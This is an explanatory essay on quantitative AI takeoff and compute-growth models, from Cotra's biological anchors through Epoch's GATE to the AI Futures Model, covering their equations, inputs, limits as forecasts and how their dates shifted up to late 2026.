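# What quantitative takeoff and compute-growth models are good for if they cannot forecast

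## The models and the quantities they compute

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI capability, or economic growth, rises as AI does a growing share of research and other work. Its equations link money, chips, algorithms and labour, and a computer uses them to simulate how these change over time. For decades before anyone built such a model, people guessed when human-level AI would arrive. Some, including Hans Moravec in 1988 and later Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, estimated how many operations a second a brain performs and when computers would match it.

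The current line of models starts with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. Cotra was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where her colleague Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, built that loop into a model of the world economy in 2025. Two more models come from the people behind "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. The newer one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes with a short history of these models.

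### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Training and running an AI system both take arithmetic operations. A developer can improve the system by paying for more operations or by finding algorithms that get more out of each one. Effective compute combines the two in one measure, the number of physical operations multiplied by a factor S for software efficiency. Epoch AI measures S relative to the start of 2025 in GATE, its model of the economy. If a laboratory finds a way to reach the same performance with half the operations, S doubles, and the laboratory has twice the effective compute with the same chips.

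The models next estimate how much work AI can automate with a given amount of compute. They treat all economically useful work as a set of tasks, ordered by how much effective compute AI needs to do each one. In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do stays constant until training compute reaches a threshold. Above the threshold, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same share, until AI can do every task. Epoch takes no position on which tasks come first.

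Even when AI can do a task, the number of AI workers available to do it depends on the compute left over for running the systems. Epoch assumes that replacing one human worker takes at least 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. Its figure for all the compute available to run AI at the start of 2025 is 10^28 operations a year. At 10^24 operations per worker, that would be enough for ten thousand workers on the hardest task.

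The tasks that people still do also limit the gains from automation. In an example from Epoch, the labour available for a third of all tasks becomes infinite. With a moderate setting for how easily tasks can substitute for one another, the total across all tasks rises only 2.25 times, because the other two thirds hold it back.

These pieces form a loop. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research. The loop contains a smaller one, in which AI does AI research and raises S directly, without the wait for new factories. The five models differ considerably in how much of each loop they include.

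### The research equation

To close the loop a modeller has to say how much progress a given amount of research buys. GATE's answer, which Epoch uses for software and hardware alike, takes this form:

g = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, and I is the research input per year, which Epoch counts in dollars. The constant θ (theta) scales the equation to match the growth rate observed at the start. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra input helps. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers get in each other's way and do less than twice the work. The exponent φ (phi) determines how much harder each advance makes the next one. If φ is above zero, research input has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady, which is the central idea of what economists call semi-endogenous growth.

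The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/φ, is the returns to research. If input grows at a steady 10% a year, S eventually grows at r times 10%, so it doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input. If instead AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, input rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for I then makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ−φ). Each doubling of S comes faster than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, in which case growth from this loop alone slows toward zero.

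Epoch's defaults for software are λ = 0.14 and r = 1.25, which makes φ about 0.11. Doubling S then lowers the growth rate by about 7%, doubling the input raises it by about 10%, and doubling both raises it by only about 2%. The research Epoch drew on found values of r between 0.5 and 3 in various kinds of software. At r = 0.5, with the same λ, doubling both would lower the growth rate by about 9%. For hardware, Epoch uses r = 5.2. In GATE, Epoch also multiplies the growth rate by a factor that shrinks to zero as S nears an assumed ceiling.

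### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

Not knowing whether r is 0.5 or 3 is parameter uncertainty, meaning that the modeller has the equations but lacks the right numbers to put into them. Modellers usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and the computer repeatedly draws one value from each, runs the model and records the result, often thousands of times. The results form a distribution, which can be used to find a median date or the share of runs in which some milestone comes before 2030. Inputs that are probably correlated, such as the difficulties of two related skills, can be drawn jointly.

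Structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations are right, including what they leave out. Epoch's paper *GATE* (2025) lists several things its model omits, including the supply and quality of training data. If data turns out to limit AI progress, no value of r will correct the omission, and a million random draws will not reveal it, because every draw uses the same equations.

### From biological anchors to a feedback loop

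Cotra's report estimated when somebody would be able to afford the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, describes the report's two-part model as probabilistic.

The first half estimates how much compute the training would need. Nobody could measure this in 2020, so Cotra reasoned from biology. The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 operations. The highest is all the computation that took place over the evolution of brains. In between are anchors based on neural networks with about the brain's capability. Their training compute depends on how long the system must work before it gets feedback on how well it did, which might be years for the longest tasks. Cotra divided 90% of the probability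 among the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

The second half projects the largest training run that anyone could afford in each future year, based on the falling price of computation, growing willingness to spend and improving algorithms. Comparing the two halves gives the probability that affordable compute will have overtaken the requirement by each year, with a median of 2050. Cotra set the curves for spending and algorithms in advance, and advances in AI do not speed up its development in this model.

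Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is, to a first approximation, Cotra's model with a term for self-improvement, which is how Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats it. But Davidson also wanted to estimate how long takeoff would last. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The model therefore needs the distance in effective compute between those two points as well as Cotra's requirement. If full automation takes 10^36 operations and the distance is a factor of ten thousand, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^32.

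The simulation splits AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. At each step, the share of tasks that AI can do and the compute available for AI workers and experiments determine the research input. A semi-endogenous equation turns that input into better algorithms and chips. These raise effective compute, which automates more tasks in the next step.

Some of the model's inputs come from data. Davidson calculated the figure of 5.2 for hardware, which Epoch later borrowed, by dividing the growth in computation per dollar of graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 by the growth in cumulative research spending over the same years. The distance from 20% to 100% is not based on a similar data series. Davidson noted that the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations and that, in his opinion, AI was nowhere near the 20% mark. This sets an upper limit on the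 distance but gives little indication of how far below that limit it lies. Epoch wrote the code for the model, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs. With Davidson's own settings, takeoff lasts about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

### GATE and the sources of its numbers

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is an integrated assessment model, a type common in climate research that links a technical system to an economy. It differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it handles investment. A fictional "social planner" divides the world's output at every moment among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and AI. The planner chooses the split that gives a representative household the most satisfaction from consumption over all future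 time, with later years counting for less. No formula gives the best plan, so a computer searches for it numerically.

By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, though users can turn on a setting that makes this uncertain. The planner has an incentive to invest everything at once, but the cost of adding chips rises steeply when the stock expands fast, and waste heat caps total computation at about 2 × 10^38 operations a year. The model produces paths over time for world output, consumption, investment, compute and the share of tasks automated.

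Epoch publishes a reason for every default in GATE, which makes it a good example of what such models are based on. The inputs below are ordered roughly from best measured to least.

| Input | Default | Range | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year | about $106 to $117 trillion | Official figure for 2023, plus growth |
| Time needed to expand chip production | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Construction records of 635 chip factories, 1990 to 2020 |
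| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10^25 operations | none given | Estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra from its test scores and hardware |
| Effect of extra research input (λ), software | 0.14 | 0.06 to 1, roughly | A study of the chess program Stockfish, adjusted for prices |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10^4 times the 2025 level | 10^2 to 10^12 | Three rough arguments that disagree widely |
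| Effective compute to train AI that can do every task | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological anchors |

The input in the last row has the most influence on the automation curve, and nobody has measured it. Its default is about sixty billion times the compute that Epoch gives for the largest training run at the start, and the range around it spans a factor of a hundred million. It comes from Cotra's 2020 comparison of AI with brains and evolution, which still sets the scale of this 2025 economic model. Another input sets the compute at which automation starts to climb. Epoch puts that point near 10^30.5 operations, about the level it expected compute to reach after a decade of growth, and says it has only weak evidence for the choice.

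### Models built on coding tests

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. By 2025, the time horizon had been doubling every few months, and *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) built the timelines model for AI 2027 on this trend. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty copies for every human engineer it employs, each working at thirty times the best engineer's speed.

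Their first method extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that such a coder would need. It starts from the measured performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. METR's data gave a doubling time of 7 months over 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on, and the two forecasters used their judgement to settle on 4.5 months. They chose the required horizon almost entirely by judgement. Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months, and Lifland put it at 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

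At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold is 10 doublings away from 15 minutes and Lifland's is about 16. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes just under four years and reaching Lifland's takes just over six. But both forecasters gave a probability of 40% or more to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. That choice later drew heavy criticism. Under the superexponential trend, the times fall to about two and a half years and three years. The simulation draws all these inputs at random, adds time for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

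The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. They listed the abilities such an AI would still need to become a superhuman coder, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland gave 3 months for large codebases (80% range 0.5 to 18) and 6 months for working without ready-made tests (0.8 to 45). A final 5.5 months covered gaps they had not thought of. In April 2025 the two methods gave medians of 2027 or 2028.

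The AI Futures Model replaced this model in December 2025. It still uses METR's trend to set how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, but it models the research around that milestone in much more detail. Coding labour and compute for experiments together determine the rate of experimentation. Each is a poor substitute for the other, so even with unlimited coders, a shortage of chips would soon limit experimentation. The model multiplies this rate by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. Research effort then enters an equation of the same kind as GATE's, with its own exponent for how quickly ideas become harder to find.

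In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste up to the level of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers. Whether this last stage accelerates depends on a comparison much like that between λ and φ. If a doubling of effective compute improves the AI's taste by more than it raises the difficulty of further progress, taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the one before. With Lifland's inputs, this happens in 38% of the simulated runs. AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

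Unlike the AI Futures Model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate research taste from software engineering. The two models have different equations, so no random draw of inputs turns the AI Futures Model into METR's.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a back-of-the-envelope version, Daniel Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift at the Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every 5 months.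 Growing from 1 to 19 then takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

Even the present uplift is partly a guess. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The full version of the model also began to simulate the leading AI's training run, because a better algorithm has little effect until someone trains a system with it. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this change makes takeoff somewhat slower.

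The latest revision, in November 2026, kept the equations and input distributions but used only some of the Monte Carlo runs. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, and kept only the simulated histories that matched. The median date for an AI that can replace the best human researchers was then February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's effect on research had been growing more slowly in the remaining histories.

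## Forecasting and the other uses of a model

When a takeoff model produces a date, what the date means depends on what its user asserts along with it. A one-line model is enough to show this. Leave out the feedback loop, and suppose that compute grows at a steady pace until there is enough to train AI that can do every task. The wait in years is then:

W = (R − C) / k

R is the compute required and C is the compute of the largest training run so far, both as powers of ten. k is the number of powers of ten that developers gain each year. Epoch's defaults put R at 36.5 and C at 25.7 at the start of 2025, and its trend of five powers of ten a decade gives k = 0.5. The wait, (R − C)/k, is 21.6 years, ending in 2046.

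Someone who says that AI will be able to do every task in 2046 is making a forecast. They are vouching for both the inputs and the equation, and they are wrong if such AI arrives at a very different time. A conditional forecast is more guarded, for example that AI will be able to do every task in 2046 if compute keeps growing tenfold every two years. If growth stops in 2030, this statement has not been shown to be false. It is wrong only if growth continues and the AI does not arrive on time.

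A scenario is one combination of inputs that someone thinks through without saying how likely it is. For example, Epoch's low value of 33 for R leads to 2039, and a government might ask what it would do in that case. An explanation starts from the outcome and looks for the cause. Suppose such AI arrived late in 2035 and compute had grown tenfold every year. Doubling k halves the wait, so the equation would explain the early date, provided that compute had been the constraint on AI.

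Conditional forecasts differ in how many of their assumptions they state as conditions. A cautious forecaster can make the value of R a condition, then the assumption that only compute limits AI, and finally the equation itself. With all three as conditions, the forecast is pure arithmetic, so it cannot be wrong but gives no information about AI.

### Why build a model that cannot predict

The best-known list of reasons besides forecasting to build a model is in *Why Model?* (2008), by Joshua Epstein, a specialist in simulating epidemics and societies. The list's sixteen reasons include explaining, guiding data collection, bounding outcomes to plausible ranges, finding the core uncertainties and disciplining policy debate.

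Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and haven't been checked for consistency. He responds to critics who ask whether he can validate his model by asking whether they can validate their own. When a model is written down as equations, other people can at least rerun it, alter an assumption and see how the results change.

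Epstein also points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when or where the next one will strike. The comparison makes takeoff models look a little better supported than they are, because geologists have a great deal of evidence for plate tectonics besides earthquakes, and nobody has similar evidence for GATE's curve relating compute to the share of tasks AI can do. His example of the simple equations for the spread of a disease is a closer match. Those equations are wrong in detail, but people learned from them that an epidemic has a threshold, growing if each case infects more than one other person and otherwise dying out. The research equation has a similar threshold at r = 1, which a reader can learn from the equation without knowing the value of r.

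Some of the sixteen reasons are closer to prediction than they look. Bounding an outcome, for example, means claiming that it will fall inside a range, and that claim can turn out to be false. Epstein allows for this by describing the sixteen as reasons other than prediction "at least in this bald sense".

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explained why nobody can prove such a model true in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. Scientists were using computer models to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and many called their models "verified" or "validated".

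The argument starts from the claim that proof is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can interfere. Suppose a colleague promises to stay home and work if it rains. If it rains and the colleague is out because of a death in the family, the promise was sincere but incomplete, since it did not allow for other events. Finding the colleague at home would not prove that it was raining, either. Models of nature are always open, because nobody knows all the inputs and every measurement depends on further assumptions.

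A good fit to data does not show that a model is correct. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out, making a faulty model look correct. Modellers also tend to adjust a model until it fits, which Oreskes and colleagues call "forced empirical adequacy". In GATE, for example, the constant θ guarantees that the research equation matches the initial growth rate, so the match is no evidence for the equation. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that re-examined groundwater models years later. None of the models had predicted accurately.

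They still think models have uses. Data can support a model to some degree, and a model can show where new measurements would help most. But they think models are most useful for challenging what people already believe, because a model can easily confirm the biases of the people who built it.

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks people should usually ask whether data support the claim that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than whether they support "the model" itself. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they deliberately simplified it. A model might do the job once by luck, so to rely on it again, people need evidence that it very probably will do the job whenever users of a certain kind apply it in a certain way and in certain circumstances. Adequacy therefore depends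 on the users and their methods as well as on how closely the model resembles the world. For example, even very accurate equations explain little to someone who cannot follow them.

One of Parker's examples is a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. It had to run fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme. Its builders could not wait until 2100 to test it, so they simulated past years and checked whether the model correctly placed water levels in important lakes above or below the point where damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked whether experts and local stakeholders found the resulting drop in flood damage plausible. These tests give indirect evidence, and the plausibility check is weak because the experts might share the modellers' mistakes.

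Climate scientists already judge models by how well they suit a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables. In macroeconomics, Olivier Blanchard has argued for different classes of model for different purposes.

Parker suggests that if nobody can show a model is adequate for prediction, modellers could look for an easier purpose, such as showing that an outcome is possible. This is sensible, but it also lets any modeller whose forecast fails say afterwards that the model was for exploring possibilities. Oreskes and colleagues had already objected that people can loosen a standard until a model meets it, and asked who decides what is acceptable.

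Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate models of data when some people generate the data and others use it. GATE could have a similar problem, since anyone can run it on Epoch's website for purposes that Epoch never considered.

### What the modellers say about their own results

Epoch AI tells users that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts and do not represent Epoch's own view of the future. The outputs depend on the choice of equations as well as on the numbers put into them. Epoch considers the model most useful for studying the broad, qualitative dynamics of automation under the assumption that only more computation and better algorithms improve AI. It considers the quantitative results much less reliable. *GATE* also presents the model as a way to structure debate between economists and AI researchers.

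Taken strictly, Epoch's advice makes the equations part of what each result assumes, so a result could be wrong only if the software failed to find the planner's best plan, which Epoch warns can happen for some inputs. But Epoch also claimed more when it announced *GATE* in March 2025. It recommended reading the results as a qualitative description of dynamics that "we are likely to see", which is a forecast even without a date or a growth rate.

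Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a more limited claim for Cotra's model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. A bound is easier to get right than a date, but to be useful it has to be tight enough to rule out something people believed.

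The AI Futures Model's developers adjust its results when they publish their own forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland put his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages that the model leaves out.

### The sceptic's argument

If the modellers themselves distrust the numbers, it is fair to ask why anyone should act on them. *The practical value of flawed models*, a defence of such models, quotes a critic who writes as titotal and objects to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". A general version of the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

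1. A model helps a decision only by changing what somebody expects.
2. A model that forecasts badly should not change what anybody expects.
3. So a model that forecasts badly cannot help a decision.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

A model can improve a decision by helping someone understand the world, but only if that understanding changes what the person expects to follow from one choice or another. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that good theories help people understand the world and manage it, and even Robert Pindyck, a severe critic of climate-economy models, defends some use of models for teaching. A model that persuades someone to collect data must also change expectations to improve a decision, because there is little point in paying for a measurement that one expects to make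 no difference. The first premise is therefore hard to deny, as long as "what somebody expects" includes the likely results of each option.

The second premise is weaker, because people who say that a model forecasts badly usually mean that it gets dates wrong. It may still be right about comparisons. If a new algorithm gives developers a one-time tenfold gain in effective compute, C in the equation for W rises by 1 and the wait falls by 1/k, or two years, whatever the value of R. If the true value of R is 40 rather than 36.5, the date is wrong by seven years, but the algorithm still shortens the wait by two years.

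The sceptic can answer that this works only if the error is in R. If k is really 0.25, the better algorithm saves four years. If AI has run out of training data, extra compute may save no time. If there is a feedback loop, the better algorithm also speeds up later research and saves more than two years. "A tenfold gain in algorithms saves two years" is therefore a claim about the world that needs evidence, just as "AI will be able to do every task in 2046" does.

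A model's comparison of possible futures can be harder to test than its predicted dates, because at most one of those futures will happen. Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs in the model and see the resulting delay. But if governments impose such a cap, nobody will observe the world without it. Modellers then have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether laboratories with less compute have fallen behind by as much as the equations imply.

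GATE's own results are a good test of this exchange. With default inputs, the model's world economy grows 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) consider this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*, even though they worked on the model. The model also shows the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged to Stargate.

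Yet working with GATE changed Potlogea and Ho's minds about how much the tasks left to people hold the economy back. The effect was smaller than they had expected, as growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles to growth at once. Developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and workers could not move to new tasks when AI took over their old ones. The economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth was still "explosive", meaning above 30% a year, around full automation.

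So the qualitative result held after changes that slowed the model considerably. But Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model's vast investment is part of what drives the growth, and they cannot fully explain why it is so far above real investment. Adding doubtful investors and lower returns to developers reduces investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. All the runs also assume that AI can replace people at physical tasks without needing robots. Runs that held investment to what companies actually spend would be better evidence about the real economy.

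Potlogea and Ho conclude only that nobody should be almost certain either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will happen. This conclusion requires much less evidence than a forecast of the growth rate in 2027 would.

The second premise has another weakness. People who ignore a model still have expectations, which come from the unwritten models that Epstein describes. *The practical value of flawed models* questions whether any good plan would work however AI develops. If none would, anyone choosing a career or a policy has to rely on some forecast, and even a poor model could help if it did better than unaided judgement. Finding out whether it does would require checking its track record.

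### What would count as success

The sceptic is left with the narrower premise that people should not change an expectation because of a model without evidence that the model is reliable on that particular point. What counts as evidence depends on how the model is used. Modellers should say in advance what would count as failure, so that they cannot claim an easier purpose for the model after a bad result.

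| Use | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and the model beats a simple trend line or unaided judgement | Outcomes keep falling outside the stated ranges, or a trend line does just as well |
| Finding which assumptions matter | The same few inputs dominate under different reasonable equations, and researchers learn what to measure next | The ranking changes with the equations, or only reflects how wide a range the modeller gave each input |
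| Locating disagreement | Two people enter their own values and trace most of the gap between their conclusions to a few inputs | They agree on the inputs and still disagree, because the dispute is about something the model omits |
| Checking consistency | Someone discovers that their beliefs cannot all be true, or that together they imply something observation contradicts | The modeller can remove any contradiction by adjusting an input that nobody has measured |
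| Supporting decisions | One option does better than the others across the equations and inputs that informed people defend | The best option depends on an unmeasured input, or people would have chosen the same option without the model |

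## How well these models have forecast

Takeoff models have too short a record to show whether they forecast badly. By early December 2026, only the first of Hans Moravec's dates in the table below had passed, and it was wrong. None of the other milestones had been reached. For now, the models can be judged only by how far their dates have moved and why, and by how well forecasters predicted smaller developments along the way. Most of the older dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of the method.

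| Made | Forecaster or model | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | Human-level AI on a supercomputer | 2010 |
| 1999 | Moravec | Human-level AI | 2040 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| 2001 | Legg | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra, revised | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2040 |
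| March 2025 | GATE | AI that can do every task | 2034 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 timelines model, two methods | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that can replace the best human researchers | End of 2028 |
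| November 2026 | AI Futures Model, selected runs | AI that can replace the best human researchers | February 2027 |

With GATE's default values, the one-line formula gave 2046, twelve years later than GATE's own result of 2034. The formula has no feedback loop and no planner who invests a large share of world output in AI.

The two rows for December 2025 come from the same model with the same person's inputs, but their dates are a year apart. A superhuman coder is a higher bar, since it also has to be fast and cheap. But the late 2030 date is the median of many random runs, while December 2031 comes from a single run with every input set to its median. These methods can give quite different answers even for the same milestone.

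Several newspapers made a misleading comparison in January 2026 when they reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the arrival of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that they had compared 2027, the year he had once thought most likely, with the new model's median, in some cases one based on Lifland's inputs. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its most likely date. Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

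### Moves that came from judgement

The largest recorded changes in AGI forecasts had little to do with any model. The probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040 suggest that his median AGI date was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. His AGI median dropped to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022.

Lifland's forecast for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024. He attributes one drop to having badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and another partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Early results from the coding model, along with higher test scores than he had guessed, then moved his forecast to 2032. So the model accounts for at most three years of the change, compared with 25 from judgement.

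Cotra also relied largely on judgement when she moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040. She had settled on a lower bar for transformative AI, which was AI that could automate AI research, and she had seen deep learning keep improving with scale for two more years.

### The revision of December 2025

The AI Futures Model's date for the superhuman coder was 3.25 to 5 years later than that of the AI 2027 model it replaced, depending on which version of the old model is compared. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

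| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Equations, including a bug |
| Compute for experiments added as an input to research | 1 year | Equations |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Judgement about inputs |
| Other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year | New data for 0.6 years, judgement for the rest |

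The first row covers two problems with the old model. First, it left out diminishing returns to software research, where each advance makes the next one harder. If AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency in the model grew twice as fast forever. Its builders hadn't noticed this assumption. Second, they assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. About half of the resulting error came from a programming bug, and the other half from an optimistic choice of curve.

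About three of the five years came from changed equations, and only 0.6 from events since April. This counts against the earlier forecast, because no new data was needed to see that research gets harder. Davidson's model had included that two years before.

Lifland had allowed for unknown errors of this sort. In April 2025 the model's output with his inputs was December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again set his forecast later than the new model's.

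### The shortening of November 2026

In August 2026 the forecasts had barely moved since April. The AI Futures Project had just found that three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously influenced their choices, and Lifland had looked at the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

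Then METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. It estimated that progress there had doubled in speed, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues had not expected the resulting speed-up from AI of 1.7 times. In August, their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

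New data from a single report was the main cause of the sharp shortening, since the model's equations stayed the same. Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

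They also tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI sped them up gave the middle of 2028. The runs of the full AI Futures Model that matched METR's report gave February 2027, between five months and about a year and a half earlier than the extrapolations. The model's date is earlier partly because further automation speeds up research in the model, and partly because the runs that matched usually start with AI that already has better research taste.

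A model that has just been badly wrong is a questionable basis for the next forecast. Keeping only the runs that match the unexpected result means relying on input values that the forecasters considered very unlikely three months earlier. If AI sped up Anthropic's research for a reason the equations leave out, those runs match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

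Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

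People who had built earlier models mostly moved in the same direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines because AI was speeding up research by much more than he had expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much. She wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

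Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but by *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) had come to think that forecasters were moving too fast. METR's report is about AI automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that this will happen but doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, since AI may need data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect. The AI Futures Model treats superintelligence as one more research milestone, and METR's findings don't bear on whether that is correct. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic had more compute for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration.

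Tadepalli's first point seems right, and it affects the two November forecasts differently. The forecast of an AI researcher in 2027 rests on evidence, though few people have seen it, while the forecast of AI that outdoes experts in every field depends on an assumption that was in the model all along. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted the direction of the update but put the chance of an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also complained that many people were only now making changes that public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI should have prompted months before.

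### Scoring a forecast on what actually happened

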